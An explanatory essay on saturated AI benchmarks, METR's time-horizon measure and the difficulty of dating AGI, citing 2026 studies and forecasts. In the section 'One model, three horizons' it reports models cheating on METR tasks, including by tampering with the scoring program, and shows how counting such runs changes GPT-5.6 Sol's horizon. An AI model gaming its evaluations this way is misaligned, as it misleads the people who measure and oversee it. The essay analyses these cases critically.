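A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. When o1 passed the estimated expert level on MMLU, most researchers moved on to harder exams and to tests in which models have to act, rather than concluding that AGI had arrived. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, and by November several models had scores close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but the argument about AGI continued.

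In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He gave Claude Fable 5.2 open-ended jobs, such as starting a business and turning a small keyboard into a game console. He calls it "almost" AGI because in many tasks it still falls well behind people in important respects. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so a definition that included them would put the model further from AGI.

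Critics can reasonably replace a saturated test, without moving the goalposts, if the definition of AGI stays the same and the old test covered only part of it. They are harder to defend if they treated the low score on the old test as a sign that AGI was decades away, because a test whose scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in half a year was never good evidence of that.

A fast rise in scores can also exaggerate how much a model has improved. Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%. But on Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark, it scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Kaliaperumal suggests that Opus 5 may have trained on material similar to the ARC-AGI-3 games.

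### Benchmarks that have stayed low

The benchmarks in the first table are well known partly because their scores rose quickly, so they may not be typical. A fairer sample would include every benchmark that started with low scores in a given year, whether or not anyone still reports results for it. Developers have little reason to publish a score that hasn't improved, so a list based on their reports would miss many benchmarks where progress was slow.

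The Remote Labor Index has one of the lowest current scores. In nine months, its best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% of freelance projects, so most are still undone. However, the odds of success grew at a rate that would multiply them by about 15 in a year, faster than on SWE-bench Verified. Two scores are too few for a forecast, but they show that even a low score can be rising quickly.

Other low scores have already risen, including those on AutomationBench. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

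Long-term memory storage is a better candidate for a lasting weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero points for it, although the models came out more than two years apart. Newer models might do better, especially if the rules let them keep notes.

Models have also had weak results on tasks that require judgment. The research organisation METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. These tasks are too new to tell whether the weakness will last.

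Progress could plausibly be slower here, because much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check the result, and is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. If this does slow progress, the benchmarks that rose quickly are a poor guide to the rest, because most of them have answers that a computer can check.

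### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR proposed a scale that seems to avoid some of these problems because everyone understands its units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and gave the same tasks to models.

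The horizon comes from a curve that relates success to task length. If *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and *β* is 0.7. It succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, about 80% of those that take four hours, and about 20% of those that take 64 hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore about four hours. The model may finish a 16-hour task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work.

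METR used task length because agents had more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. But when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR noted that the link to real-world impact was unclear. At the time, agents couldn't reliably do even fairly simple office work, such as a remote assistant's.

Many readers have still treated the measure as a forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common suggestion on social media that a rising line on a chart of software tasks means AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

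### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ only in how METR counted cheating. A model cheats when it gets a task marked as solved in a way the task's designers didn't intend, for example by tampering with the scoring program.

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures gives the lowest time horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives something in between. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but the model might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible. Each rule can be defended, though counting cheating as success is the hardest to defend if the aim is to measure useful work.

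The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that speed, the choice of rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress. METR didn't consider the figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks couldn't measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models, published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, which should help with the 16-hour limit, and more open-ended ones, including the evaluation-design task on which models did so badly. Some capabilities still grew exponentially.

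### From a horizon to a date

To read a date for AGI off this scale, one first has to choose a task length that would count as AGI. This table shows how long GPT-5.6 Sol's successors would need to reach a horizon of one working month or one working year, if horizons kept doubling every four months from June 2026:

| Starting horizon | Until 167 hours (a month of work) | Until 2,000 hours (a year of work) |
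|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 16 months | 30 months |
| 71 hours | 5 months | 19 months |
| 270 hours | Already passed | 12 months |

These dates are for a success rate of 50%, which would be poor for an employee. With the curve from the earlier example, requiring 80% success makes each date eight months later, and requiring 99% makes it about 26 months later.

One would also have to show that the tasks represent everything AGI requires. A model that completes half of all year-long software projects might still be unable to run a meeting or learn an unfamiliar trade. A person who spends a year on a project also learns from colleagues and earlier mistakes, and a test of separate tasks may not measure that kind of learning.

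Results from real work suggest that the difference matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, a length well below even the lowest of METR's values for Sol. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

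In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such data with METR's trend at a success rate of 80%. He finds that the horizons extrapolated from the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing. A factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress at METR's rate. Part of the gap may come from different ways of judging success, since real tasks are often vaguely defined and METR's are not. But a forecast of what AI will do at work has to account for vague tasks too. OpenAI's figures also show fast progress from a lower starting point, so they are better evidence for a later date than for a standstill.

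### How stable the trend is

Even on METR's own tasks, a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 with a small improvement, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. A trend that includes growth through the 2-to-30-minute range could overstate how fast horizons will grow later.

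The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

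The speed of progress could also change. In November 2026, METR reported that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of this to AI models helping with the research. A gap that would have taken four years to close at the old speed would take 2.1 years at the new one, or between 1.4 and 2.7 years across the confidence interval.

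Some forecasters expect this help to speed up progress a lot very soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, who now thinks an "intelligence explosion" will probably happen in 2027. It also quotes a skeptic who complains that METR's report "is missing too much". The complaint is fair, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations. The result covers one company and one index of scores. It is a good reason to doubt that progress will stay at its old speed, but a weak basis for predicting an intelligence explosion in a particular year.

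### What a dated forecast needs

Costa examined whether the public record can support forecasts that give dates. His audit is a single-author preprint with evidence up to 12 August 2026, and it covers only a selection of 62 AI systems.

Some forecasts use planned growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) to predict ability. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. None of the open-weight systems in the sample has a METR horizon, and none of the closed ones from 2026 has a compute estimate. A forecast that links compute to METR horizons therefore rests on seven closed systems from before 2026 and has to assume that newer ones follow the same pattern.

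METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73.2%), though Costa doesn't fault METR for this. Averaging 52 independent measurements would reduce random error by a factor of about seven, but it wouldn't reduce any error the results share, such as a bad rule for handling cheating or human completion times that are too long. A forecast that treats the results as independent will give too narrow a range of dates.

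Costa also compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's task sets 1.0 and 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the two sets of horizons has a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. So when one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on version 1.0 would double about every 5.8 months on version 1.1, with no change in the models. Across the confidence interval, that doubling time ranges from 5.0 to 6.9 months.

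Combining old results for early models with new results for later ones could make part of this change look like faster progress. Seven systems are too few to correct for it precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. His method also ignores measurement error in the old horizons, and such error usually makes a slope look smaller than it is.

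The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of test. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the gaps between models are almost a third larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, but about the same on both tests in log-odds. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores is 1.31 in percentage points and 0.98 in log-odds.

Costa doesn't rule out forecasting, but he wants forecasters to state exactly what they are predicting, which version of a test and which scaffold they used, how they linked old and new versions, which data are missing, and how far their sources depend on each other. He also wants them to fix their method in advance and check it against past results. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026 would have failed that check by September.
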